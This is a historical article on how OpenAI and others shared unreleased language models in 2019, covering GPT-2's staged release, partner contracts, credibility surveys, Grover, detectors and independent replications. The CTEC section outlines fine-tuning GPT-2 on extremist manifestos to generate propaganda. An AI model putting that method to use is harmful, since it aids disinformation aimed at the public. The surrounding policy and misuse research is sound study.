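# Sharing Unreleased AI Models with Outside Experts and Other Laboratories

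## GPT-2 and the habit of open publication

In pre-release sharing, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer gives chosen outsiders access to a trained model before releasing it to the public. The outsiders can be academics, organisations that specialise in testing models, government agencies or rival laboratories. They look for dangerous abilities and likely misuses while the developer can still change its plans. GPT-2, a text-generating model, is an early and unusually well-documented case. OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it in February 2019 but did not publish it in full until that November. Shevlane, whose doctoral thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, knew of no earlier attempt to change how AI researchers share their work because of its risks.

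### Code, data, computing power and weights

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it gives each possible next word a probability, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the rule as a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

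Here x is the passage, s₁ to sₙ are its words (or pieces of words) in order, and the bar means "given". For "the cat sat", the model multiplies the probabilities of "the", of "cat" after "the", and of "sat" after "the cat". To write text, a program draws a next word according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Predicting text well requires a lot of grammar and some general knowledge, so the same model can also answer questions, translate or summarise, though GPT-2 did these tasks much worse than the best specialised systems of its day.

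Training such a model takes code, data and computing power. The code defines a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and the procedure for training it. For data, Radford and colleagues collected web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users, as a simple sign that someone had found the page worth reading. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Computing power is needed to run the network over this text repeatedly and adjust the strengths of the connections between its units until its predictions improve. Those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and the largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them. No one sets them by hand, so they exist only after someone has paid for the training.

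A developer who publishes a paper shares a method and some test results, but a reader who wants the model still has to write the code, gather the data and pay for the computation. Publishing the code saves the reader the programming, but using it to train a large model can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the finished model and run it, copy it, or train it further on text they choose, and the developer cannot take it back.

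The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated what it would cost someone who had the code to produce the weights. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, based his estimate on GPT-2's predecessor, which took eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had roughly ten times the parameters, so he assumed it would need eighty processors for a month. Renting them from Amazon would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice as much with trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors, for around $20,000. By these rough estimates, a company or a government could afford to train the model, but most individuals could not.

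### The custom before 2019

Before 2019, machine-learning researchers expected one another to publish their work in full. As Shevlane describes the routine, a team changed something in how it built or trained a model, measured the result on standard tests, wrote a conference paper of about eight pages, and uploaded the code to a public site such as GitHub. Colleagues also expected the team to release any dataset it had built for the project and, where training was expensive, the model's weights. Reviewers viewed papers that linked to these materials favorably. The expectation was not legally binding, and researchers did not always meet it. Google and Facebook, for example, both trained models on internal datasets that they did not release.

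Researchers published code and weights partly so that others could check their results and partly so that others could build on them. Other researchers could use the code to repeat an experiment, as they would a biologist's laboratory notebook, and the weights to confirm that the model performed as reported. In 2018 Google had published BERT, a language model of the same family as GPT-2, with its weights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, pointed out that BERT had set off a great deal of further research within half a year, because other groups could adapt it to their own problems without paying to train it. EFF also thought the custom had a useful influence on companies, which have commercial reasons to keep code and data private, because an open research culture gave them a social reason to publish anyway. University researchers still depend on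 such releases. In July 2026, Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* called open models "a lifeline for academic research".

Under this custom authors had a claim to citation and little else. They could not stop anyone from using a published idea or model, and no step in the process asked whether the thing was safe to hand out. (Why the field had so few rules of that kind is a subject of its own.)

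### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI had signaled that it might depart from the custom of open publication. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Some of its staff also helped write a report that year on malicious uses of AI, which raised the possibility of delaying or withholding some findings. Meanwhile, employees were trying out GPT-2 internally, and a senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that people who saw its output said not to release it before the American midterm elections in November 2018. The same person remembered generating false news stories about Brexit in an airport around the turn of the year and being startled at how good they had become.

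Two further motives came out in those interviews. First, staff expected models to improve quickly and wanted the field to practise withholding something before it became urgent to do so. Second, in January 2019 a Google team working on a related design had listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications, and OpenAI's staff concluded that they should speak first if they wanted to frame the subject as a risk.

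OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model in four sizes and feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). In the best-known sample, the model continued an invented news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and named a biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI acknowledged that only about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics, and that the model could do badly on technical ones.

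OpenAI published the paper, the smallest model with its weights, and code for generating text from it. It held back the weights of the three larger models, the training code and the dataset. However, Shevlane notes that the public repository contained some of the code needed for training, and the paper told readers how to assemble a similar dataset. The licence asked users to act responsibly and to label text generated by the model, but it is doubtful that anyone could have enforced this, and Shevlane knew of no attempt to do so.

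OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It also conceded that other researchers had the technical ability to reproduce and publish the model. It hoped to gain time for discussion and promised to return to the question in six months.

### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI's plan looked like an open-ended partial release. In its May update, OpenAI first called the approach "staged release" and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The pauses were meant to let people study each model, debate its effects, and see what happened in the world before the next one came out. In the same update, OpenAI began sharing the larger models with selected research partners.

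| Released in 2019 | Parameters in early texts | Parameters in later texts | Score on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | 46.0% |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | 55.5% |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | 60.1% |
| November | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 63.2% |

The two columns of sizes describe the same four models. OpenAI explained in its code repository that its original counts were wrong, so texts from the first half of 2019 use 117M and 345M for the models later called 124M and 355M. Most writers call the largest "1.5B" either way. The last column, taken from Radford and colleagues, gives a rough idea of what each stage added. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when guessing it requires the long context. On this measure, the biggest gain came in May and the smallest in November.

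Before each stage of the release, OpenAI considered factors including how easily people could generate coherent text with a model of that size, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and whether anyone had seen misuse. In August, OpenAI said it expected to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model changed its mind. Neither did. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

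Most of OpenAI's reasons for the last step suggested that it would change little. In a survey, readers had rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the model already public. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Other groups had also released larger language models by then. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release, and partly to help people building detectors of machine-written text. Nine months without clear signs of misuse are weak evidence that the delay prevented anything, since they are equally consistent with a model that was never very dangerous or with misuse that nobody noticed.

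### The quarrel

Reactions to the decision split roughly by profession. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for media attention that damaged academic openness, while people in AI policy were largely pleased that somebody had taken a first step. The researchers pointed out that GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of a published design and beat the previous record on one standard test by less than one point. EFF added that OpenAI had let a few journalists, but no academics, use the full model, which produced headlines about a robot apocalypse and no independent study of the risk. EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the product's maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. With GPT-2, there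 was no maker to tell and no date for publication. Hugh Zhang argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in the online AI magazine The Gradient, that secrecy is a suitable defence against destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but not against deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as Photoshop did. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end.

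Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that the comparison with Photoshop fails because people inform one another mainly in words. People can learn to distrust photographs, but it is hard to see how a forum could survive if most of its comments might come from machines. His main worry was fake grassroots support, which needs only short snippets, so GPT-2's frequent lack of long-range coherence would not prevent it. He also thought a case with modest stakes was a good place to build habits for harder ones.

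Much of the disagreement was about whom the delay held up. Howard welcomed a couple of months of warning, but he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000, while many of those who might build defences could not. Zelikman conceded much the same about governments and large corporations. If the estimate was roughly right, withholding the weights gave some temporary protection against spammers and pranksters but very little against a state. Howard declined to say whether OpenAI should release the model. Opinion inside OpenAI was still divided years later. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, its chief executive, as saying that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights, and that not all his colleagues agreed.

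### Release, early access and talk between laboratories

The dispute was mostly about whether to release the model publicly. Releasing the weights gives everyone access and cannot be undone. A developer also has to decide whom to show the model first, and it can share the model with some outsiders without releasing it to everyone. EFF wanted academics to have the full GPT-2 even if the public did not, and Zelikman, who defended withholding it, suggested lending it to non-profit institutions under contract for defined research.

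OpenAI also had to decide what to tell other laboratories. A group able to train its own GPT-2 did not need OpenAI's copy, but if that group published its model, OpenAI would achieve nothing by withholding its own. OpenAI needed to find out who these groups were and give them reasons to wait, which it could do without sharing any weights. The February post gave an e-mail address for anyone who wanted to discuss language models, and the May update added an online form.

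## How GPT-2 and Grover were given to outside researchers

In May 2019, OpenAI opened a scheme for research partners, which it called partnership-based sharing and presented as a companion to staged release. At the end of that month, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2, and offered its largest version to researchers who wrote to request it. Both groups wanted outsiders to study the dangers of machine-written text while the strongest models were still unavailable to the public. By August, OpenAI had four partners, and the Grover team had supplied its model to more than thirty applicants.

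### OpenAI's four partners

OpenAI invited approaches from people working on bias, on publication norms or on ways to detect machine-written text, and from organisations that language models might harm. Its staff then had to approve the research, according to Shevlane. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, describe extensive negotiation with the candidates, some of whom never became partners. These four did:

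- Cornell University studied how easily readers fall for disinformation that a language model has written.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied how extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon worked on "bias probes", which are inputs chosen to bring out a model's leanings on matters such as race, gender or conspiracy theories.
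- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical detectors still recognise GPT-2's text after someone has trained the model further on specialised documents, and whether a detector built for one language model works on another.

The final version of OpenAI's report, from November, has an appendix by Cornell and one by CTEC. It gives the topics but no results for Oregon and Texas.

OpenAI granted access in two ways, and a partner could have both. It could give the partner a copy of the model to run on its own machines, under a non-commercial contract. Or it could keep the model and let the partner prompt it through a secure interface. The type of access limited what a partner could study. Researchers can test for bias through an interface, but fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on chosen text, changes its weights, so projects like those of CTEC and Texas need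 a copy. Cornell's main study needed neither a copy nor the interface, because OpenAI generated the stories and the researchers worked with the text.

The Washington team had also tried to get GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, the doctoral student who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that OpenAI offered them a demo of the second- or third-largest model, without the weights or control over the sampling method. The demo drew each word from a short list of the most likely candidates, so its text contained no very surprising words, which made it easier to detect. The team wanted to study text that was harder to detect, and they built their own model once they saw that the demo would not allow this.

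### The model-sharing agreement

OpenAI called its contract a Software Access Agreement and published a generic version in August for other organisations to adapt. Solaiman and colleagues summarise the terms.

The partner received a free licence to use the model for internal research on language processing. The licence was non-exclusive, so OpenAI could sign up others, and the partner could not transfer or sublicense it. The partner could use the model only for the approved uses listed in an exhibit to its contract. It could not pass the model to third parties, use it commercially, or publish derivative works without permission. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 would presumably be a derivative work, in which case CTEC could make an extremist version for its experiments but could not put it online.

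The partner had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and submit a written report on its main findings at the end of the evaluation period. OpenAI was deciding on a new release roughly every three months, so finished papers would often have arrived too late to affect those decisions.

The publishing clause required the partner to send OpenAI the manuscript for a safety review thirty days before submitting it to a publisher, and to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds.

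The contract heavily limited OpenAI's liability but put no limit on the partner's. OpenAI promised only that it held the rights to the model. If someone at a partner university had leaked the weights, the university could in principle have owed OpenAI for all the damage, while a university harmed by a fault in the software could have recovered little. A university's lawyers might have wanted to discuss these terms.

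The agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period. It could end sooner if one side seriously breached it and did not fix the breach within thirty days of written notice. Either side could also end it on thirty days' notice.

Suppose a partner finishes a paper on 1 September and sends it to OpenAI that day. The partner may submit the paper from 1 October. It would therefore miss a conference deadline on 20 September, and in a field that publishes mainly at conferences, the next suitable one may be months away. On 1 October the partner may submit even if OpenAI has not replied, but it may not publish, because silence does not count as approval and the summary sets no deadline for OpenAI's reply.

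OpenAI can refuse only for a safety reason, not because the findings are embarrassing. But the summary does not define what counts as a safety reason or name anyone to whom the partner could appeal, so the partner must largely trust OpenAI to act in good faith. If, for example, the evaluation period ends on 30 September and a reviewer asks for another experiment in November, the partner will no longer have a licence to run it.

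OpenAI had hoped for a contract that others could reuse, but Solaiman and colleagues conclude in its report that no single approach to sharing will suit every case. Each agreement took detailed discussion, and each new partner increased the risk of a leak.

### Cornell's test of credibility

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran two rounds of surveys. In the earlier round, they gave the models the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article, had each model write twenty continuations, and then picked the three or four most readable. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real New York Times articles. OpenAI's August announcement, which released the 774M model, quoted a single group of readers,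 of whom 72% judged the synthetic articles credible and 83% the real ones. OpenAI wrote that findings like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

Picking the best outputs by hand imitates a propagandist who has time to edit, but it hides how good the models are on average. So in the later round, which they wrote up in October 2019, Kreps and McCain took the human editor out. OpenAI generated 300 stories from each of three models, all starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out stray advertisements and similar debris. The researchers then recruited 200 readers per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each reader saw one story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, how accurate and how clear it was. The three answers add up to something between 3 and 12, and the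 researchers rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. If they did this in the simplest way, the score is

credibility = believable + accurate + clear − 2

so a reader who answers 3 to each question produces a 7.

These surveys produced the averages that OpenAI cited, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. The 355M model scored 6.07. The increase from the 355M to the 774M model was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. The increase of 0.19 points from the 774M to the 1.5B model, or about 0.06 points on each of the three questions, was not statistically significant.

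Kreps and McCain found some difference at the top of the range. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the largest model full marks, compared with fourteen for the 774M model. That difference would matter to someone who generates many stories and uses only the best, but with samples of this size, chance could easily explain a gap of five readers.

In written comments, many readers said they could not find a logical thread in what they had read, and one pointed out that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author was a machine. Solaiman and colleagues add that readers often noticed errors and explained them away, because plausibility mattered more to them than accuracy. Larger models improved mostly in accuracy, which may be why the extra size increased credibility so little.

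The study had several limits. Every story was generated from the same sentence about one event. The researchers tested the models one after another instead of assigning readers to them at random, so the groups may have differed. They compared the models only with one another, not with real news, so the scores don't measure how close any of them came to a human reporter. The readers were better educated than the American public, which the researchers thought probably made them harder to fool.

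The full model's small lead over the previous release made OpenAI "more inclined to release" it. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the size of the lead depended on which earlier model was used for comparison. The full model led the 355M model, the largest available until August, by 0.84 points, a clearly significant difference. Under staged release, a developer compares each model with the last one it published, so a series of modest steps can add up to a jump it would have hesitated to make at once.

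### CTEC's extremist models

CTEC asked whether an extremist group could use GPT-2 to generate propaganda. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie describe the work in their appendix to the report by Solaiman and colleagues. They collected texts for four ideologies. For white supremacism they used the manifestos of five attackers, and for jihadist Islamism they used English translations of several years of speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist set included 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy*. For Marxism-Leninism they used older works, including Lenin's writings, Mao's *Little Red Book* and Gaddafi's *Green Book*, because recent writing by non-state groups was scarce.

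They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. They prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and fed the last sentence of the answer back in as a new prompt. They did this three times and joined the four pieces into one text. They made about fifty such texts per model, and several dozen more without any prompt.

There is no accepted way to score a text for ideology, so the researchers measured vocabulary. They listed the words that distinguished each model's output from the others' and found terms that fitted that model's ideology. They also used a statistical program to sort all the texts into four groups by topic, and the groups matched the four ideologies well. A second sorting method clearly separated three of the ideologies but not the right-wing one. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 takes on the nuances of an ideology relatively quickly.

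This is evidence that the models acquired each movement's vocabulary, but a model can do that and still produce bad arguments. One text from the right-wing model called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in the training set had quoted its opponents in order to refute them. A jihadist text digressed into a remark about somebody's teeth. No outside readers had yet judged whether the texts were persuasive, although CTEC planned a survey of experts and laypeople.

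CTEC also ran its texts through the detector that the Grover team had put online. In a small sample, the detector labeled most of the fine-tuned models' output as human and did far worse on it than on ordinary GPT-2's. However, it almost never mislabeled text that people had written, which the researchers found somewhat reassuring. They argued that if the detector flags even one or two percent of what a network of accounts posts, an expert has reason to be suspicious.

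Whether that works depends on how rarely the detector flags human text. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of human texts and catches 2% of machine texts. In a thousand posts, it will then flag about five from a network of human writers and about twenty from an automated one, which is a usable difference. In fifty posts, it will probably flag none or one from either. If it wrongly flags 2% of human texts, it will flag both networks at the same rate.

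OpenAI published CTEC's report as an appendix to its own, although it had good safety grounds for refusing, since the report explains how to build a generator of extremist propaganda and includes samples. OpenAI released the full model in November even though the results it announced with the model included the finding that people can fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse. The study gave OpenAI little reason to treat the full model differently from the 774M version, because CTEC had not compared model sizes and anybody could already fine-tune the 774M version.

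### Grover by e-mail

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a model built to be the tool a propagandist would want. It has GPT-2's architecture, also with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but was trained on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 sites, with each article's headline, date, authors and web domain kept. An operator can fix some of these and let Grover write the rest, which makes it much easier to steer than GPT-2. For example, given a headline that links vaccines with autism and the domain of a well-known newspaper, Grover writes an article to match.

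The team paid readers on Mechanical Turk to rate the trustworthiness of articles on a scale with a maximum of 3. Propaganda from real websites scored 2.19, and Grover's rewrites scored 2.42. Grover was worse at imitating respectable news.

The team also turned Grover into a detector by further training a copy to label articles as human-written or machine-written, using 5,000 examples of each. On a balanced test, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best detectors built from other language models. Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover itself was the best defence against Grover, and that this was a reason to release strong generators publicly.

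In May, Grover's developers at first published the training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size, but not the largest generator, Grover-Mega. Researchers had to apply to Zellers for access to it. He told Shevlane that he would look up each applicant's name on Google, and that it helped to have a real-looking name "and maybe even an educational address". Zellers did not greatly fear the model himself, but he held it back partly because some colleagues feared such models and an immediate release might "rub people the wrong way".

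On 17 September the team dropped the application form and let everyone download Grover-Mega. According to the notes to the *Grover* code, they did so because several months had passed, other large language models had become public, and the model was of little use outside this line of research.

| | GPT-2 | Grover |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers applied | Online form, then negotiation | Form or e-mail to the lead author |
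| Check on the applicant | OpenAI approved the project | Web search for the name |
| What the recipient got | Weights under contract, a sampling interface, or both | Weights |
| Recipients before full release | Four organisations | More than 30 teams |
| Largest model open to all | 5 November 2019 | 17 September 2019 |

Shevlane calls the Grover procedure very insecure, which seems right, since an impostor with a plausible name could probably have got through. No identity check would have closed another gap. Anyone could download the largest detector, which was an adapted copy of the largest generator from slightly earlier in its training, and Shevlane asks whether an attacker could have converted it back. Zellers was dissatisfied too. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, he wrote that checking every applicant took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules on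 its own. He raised the idea of letting reviewers vote on releases.

OpenAI's tighter scheme had a drawback too, because few people could help with the research its decisions depended on. In April 2019 a member of OpenAI's policy team alarmed a colleague by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough research to decide well. Shevlane argues that a single laboratory can coordinate only a handful of outside projects, and that far more technical and social scientists were available than OpenAI could have negotiated with individually.

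### Whether defenders need the weights

Many AI researchers resented having to wait until OpenAI thought the model safe for the general public. EFF objected that OpenAI had gone to journalists first, and one researcher complained on Twitter, in a message Shevlane quotes, that reporters had known about the work longer than other scientists. Zellers pointed out in The Gradient that researchers looking for defences had at first received only a demo of a weaker model.

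He favoured giving researchers the weights partly because he thought that models of this quality could not yet do much harm. A news article runs to several paragraphs and draws on wide knowledge of the world, so a model has many chances to make mistakes that reveal the text as machine-written, and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to make the text convey the intended message. Like Howard, he also thought that a serious adversary could pay for its own model, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train.

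Defenders needed to be able to do what an attacker would do, such as trying other sampling methods or adapting the model to other subjects, and to train the model further to turn it into a detector. Zellers considered access through an interface as a compromise but rejected it because he expected it would either fail to stop misuse or hinder the research.

OpenAI's own detection experiments are evidence against part of this. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a published language model designed to fill gaps in text rather than write it. The detector recognised the largest GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy and consistently did better than a GPT-2 of the same size trained for the same task. The two teams used different texts and different amounts of training data, so the 95% and 92% figures are not directly comparable. But the result suggests that a good detector need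 not be a copy of the generator. It does need plenty of the generator's output, which OpenAI had published in May, with about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling setting.

The samples had to come from the largest model. Detectors trained on its text also worked on text from the smaller ones, but detectors trained on a small model's text did badly on a large model's. Researchers who had only the smaller public versions would have built detectors that worked poorly against the largest model.

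Published samples do not help much against an attacker who changes the model. A simple OpenAI detector that used GPT-2's own word probabilities was right 83% to 85% of the time on ordinary output, but its accuracy fell to 76% when the researchers fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews. CTEC saw a similar decline with its extremist models. A defender has to fine-tune the model to find out how far an attacker can get by doing so, and Zellers was right that an interface of the 2019 kind was not enough for this purpose.

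None of these detectors was good enough to use alone. If a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind catches 9,500 of the machine posts. It also flags 49,500 human posts, so about five flags in six are false. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 machine posts and wrongly flags 990 human ones. OpenAI thought that a working system would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%. The Washington team warned on its project page for *Grover* (2019) that the detector was not a complete solution and might do worse in practice than in the laboratory.

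Solaiman and colleagues point out that large platforms already have another defence that does not involve the model, which is to look for abuse in how accounts behave, including how fast someone types, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. These signals work whether a person or a program wrote the post.

Some of Shevlane's interviewees thought the technical researchers were answering the wrong question. One said that AI researchers can help a lot with detecting machine-generated text, but that they more or less "have no clue" how someone might use it to bring down a government in East Africa. Disinformation specialists might know. OpenAI's staff seem to have felt more confident about what GPT-2 could write than about what society would do with it, and their choice of Cornell and CTEC is consistent with this. Shevlane suspects that scientists tend to turn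 social questions into technical ones they are equipped to answer. Grover made a good paper, and it used more AI research to address a problem that AI research had created. Zellers conceded that detectors would achieve little unless platforms adopted them and readers cared about the difference between real and fake news.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) raises the more general objection. Publishing research can help both attackers and defenders, so the net effect depends on who gains more. A group gains little if it would have obtained the knowledge anyway or if it lacks the skill to apply it. The groups that gain most lie between these extremes, in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders' gains also depend on whether an effective remedy exists and is easy enough to spread.

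In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that defenders against AI misuse are often worse placed, because the weakness lies in ordinary social habits. Their example is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch or would want to remove. Even if a detector for fake voices existed, it might be impractical, because it would have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real callers as fake.

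They also cite the Grover team's results as evidence against its conclusion. When the team ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector can filter articles the same way. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it published its detector.

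Shevlane and Dafoe argue that even if a serious adversary could train a model anyway, one should consider all the likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Published weights most help people who have a use for the model but not the money to train it, which describes a spammer or a small extremist group fairly well. Defense often falls to companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. They offer no measurements and deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science.

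Their conclusion is about publication and does not settle whether vetted researchers should have the weights. They mention circulating tools among scientists only, as one way to favour defence. Zellers was arguing mainly for researchers' access. When Shevlane asked him why releasing a thousand machine guns together with a thousand bulletproof vests would not make the world safer, he agreed that it would not, and said that researchers should get to study the guns. Shevlane replies that examining a weapon does not always reveal a defence. That seems right, but examining the model did help defence in this case, because people who could alter it produced the fine-tuning results that showed OpenAI how fragile its detectors were.

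The strongest case was for giving GPT-2's weights to people who planned to fine-tune it or test new sampling methods, and giving other researchers samples or an interface. OpenAI's two routes allowed for this in principle, but it turned away some people with the skill to build a substitute, or offered them too little. Two students at Brown University who later copied GPT-2 had also started out wanting to study it. The Washington team, which had asked for better access to a general-purpose text generator, built one that specialised in fake news and published the code to train it.

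## What the groups able to copy GPT-2 told one another

OpenAI could decide who received GPT-2, but it could not stop other groups from training and publishing their own copies. The delay could therefore last only until the first of those groups published, even if all the others were willing to wait.

The chance that all such groups will wait falls quickly as their number grows. If each has a 10% chance of publishing within six months and decides independently, the chance that all n groups hold back is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five groups and 12% for twenty. Real groups influence one another, so a developer who knows who they are can try to improve these odds by talking to them. The cost of copying GPT-2 limited how many groups could do it, but it was hard to say by how much. Shevlane quotes an assistant professor at New York University who was confident that one person with enough computing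 power could reproduce the results in a month or two.

Solaiman and colleagues admit that before the February announcement, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories would build and publish similar systems, or how soon. Afterwards it was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", because researchers usually keep results private until they publish a paper. In August, OpenAI reported that since February it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It said these conversations were difficult because they required people to talk candidly about proprietary systems, it was unclear whom to approach inside a given organisation, and there was no settled procedure for discussing unreleased research. The count covers only groups that OpenAI found, so the real number may have been higher.

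Besides the Grover team, at least seven groups trained models of this kind in 2019:

| Group | Month | Largest model (parameters) | Contact with OpenAI before deciding | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May | Unstated | None on record | A chatbot demo, but no large GPT-2 model |
| Facebook and Harvard | June | 1.4 billion | None on record | A paper |
| Connor Leahy | June | 1.5 billion | E-mail, then a call | Smaller models |
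| AI21 | August | Unstated | None on record | A version with 345 million parameters |
| NVIDIA | August | 8.3 billion | None on record | Training code |
| Two Brown University students | August | 1.5 billion | Technical questions, unanswered | Weights and dataset |
| Salesforce | September | 1.6 billion | None | Weights |

### Companies that waited

Hugging Face, which made a conversational AI program at the time, trained its own GPT-2 model soon after the February announcement. The company publicly supports open-source AI, but in May it wrote that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that publishing one of the largest models would have been unfair to OpenAI, and that it assumed OpenAI would release the model soon anyway. Neither reason was about danger. Shevlane thinks the company probably also wanted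 to avoid a controversy.

AI21, an Israeli company, openly disagreed with OpenAI about the risk. It thought people worried too much about fake news relative to the benefits of easier and better writing, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. But it published only a version of its text generator that matched the size of the public GPT-2 and Grover models, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Its restraint is better evidence of a working norm than restraint by a company that shared OpenAI's fears, which would have had its own reason to wait.

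NVIDIA, which designs the graphics processors most groups use to train their models, announced Megatron in August. It had more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2. NVIDIA went along with the delay by withholding the weights, and a senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that it did so to avoid bad publicity. But it made the delay easier for others to end by publishing the training code, which solved the problem of splitting such a large job across many processors. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could train a GPT-2.

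To study detection, the Facebook and Harvard team trained several text generators, then trained detectors to tell the generators' text from human writing (Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, 2019, *Real or Fake?*). They did not release the largest generator. A detector trained and tested on Wikipedia text was right 76% of the time, but one trained on fiction and tested on Wikipedia was right only 59% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. In a separate test, changing the generator's design but not its training data lowered accuracy by only six or seven percentage points. So researchers who wanted to detect GPT-2's text using their own copy needed training data close to OpenAI's, and OpenAI had not published its dataset.

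Some of these people were in touch with OpenAI by the end of the year. In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues thank Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Myle Ott, one of the Facebook researchers, for comments on earlier versions.

### Connor Leahy's ultimatum

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In early June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2. He said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

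Leahy describes the work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. It took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and he spent between 600 and 800 euros of his own money. The training ran for about a week on computers that Google lent him for free. He later told Shevlane that this computing power was worth around $43,000. He had never before used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, and he estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him about 80% of what he needed. He had already posted a model slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 then available to the public.

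Leahy had admired OpenAI and took its decision as a sign of corporate greed. He also called himself a "curious hacker". He thought the mystery around GPT-2 might put off people with university or company jobs, but for him it made copying the model "much cooler". Even so, he explained his plan in an 11,000-word essay and asked readers to prove him wrong.

Leahy e-mailed OpenAI when he posted the essay. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, two of GPT-2's authors. Clark went into more detail about possible misuse than the February announcement had, using examples such as Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy had expected an imposing organization but found people much like himself. After the call he was somewhat more worried about the model but still inclined to release it.

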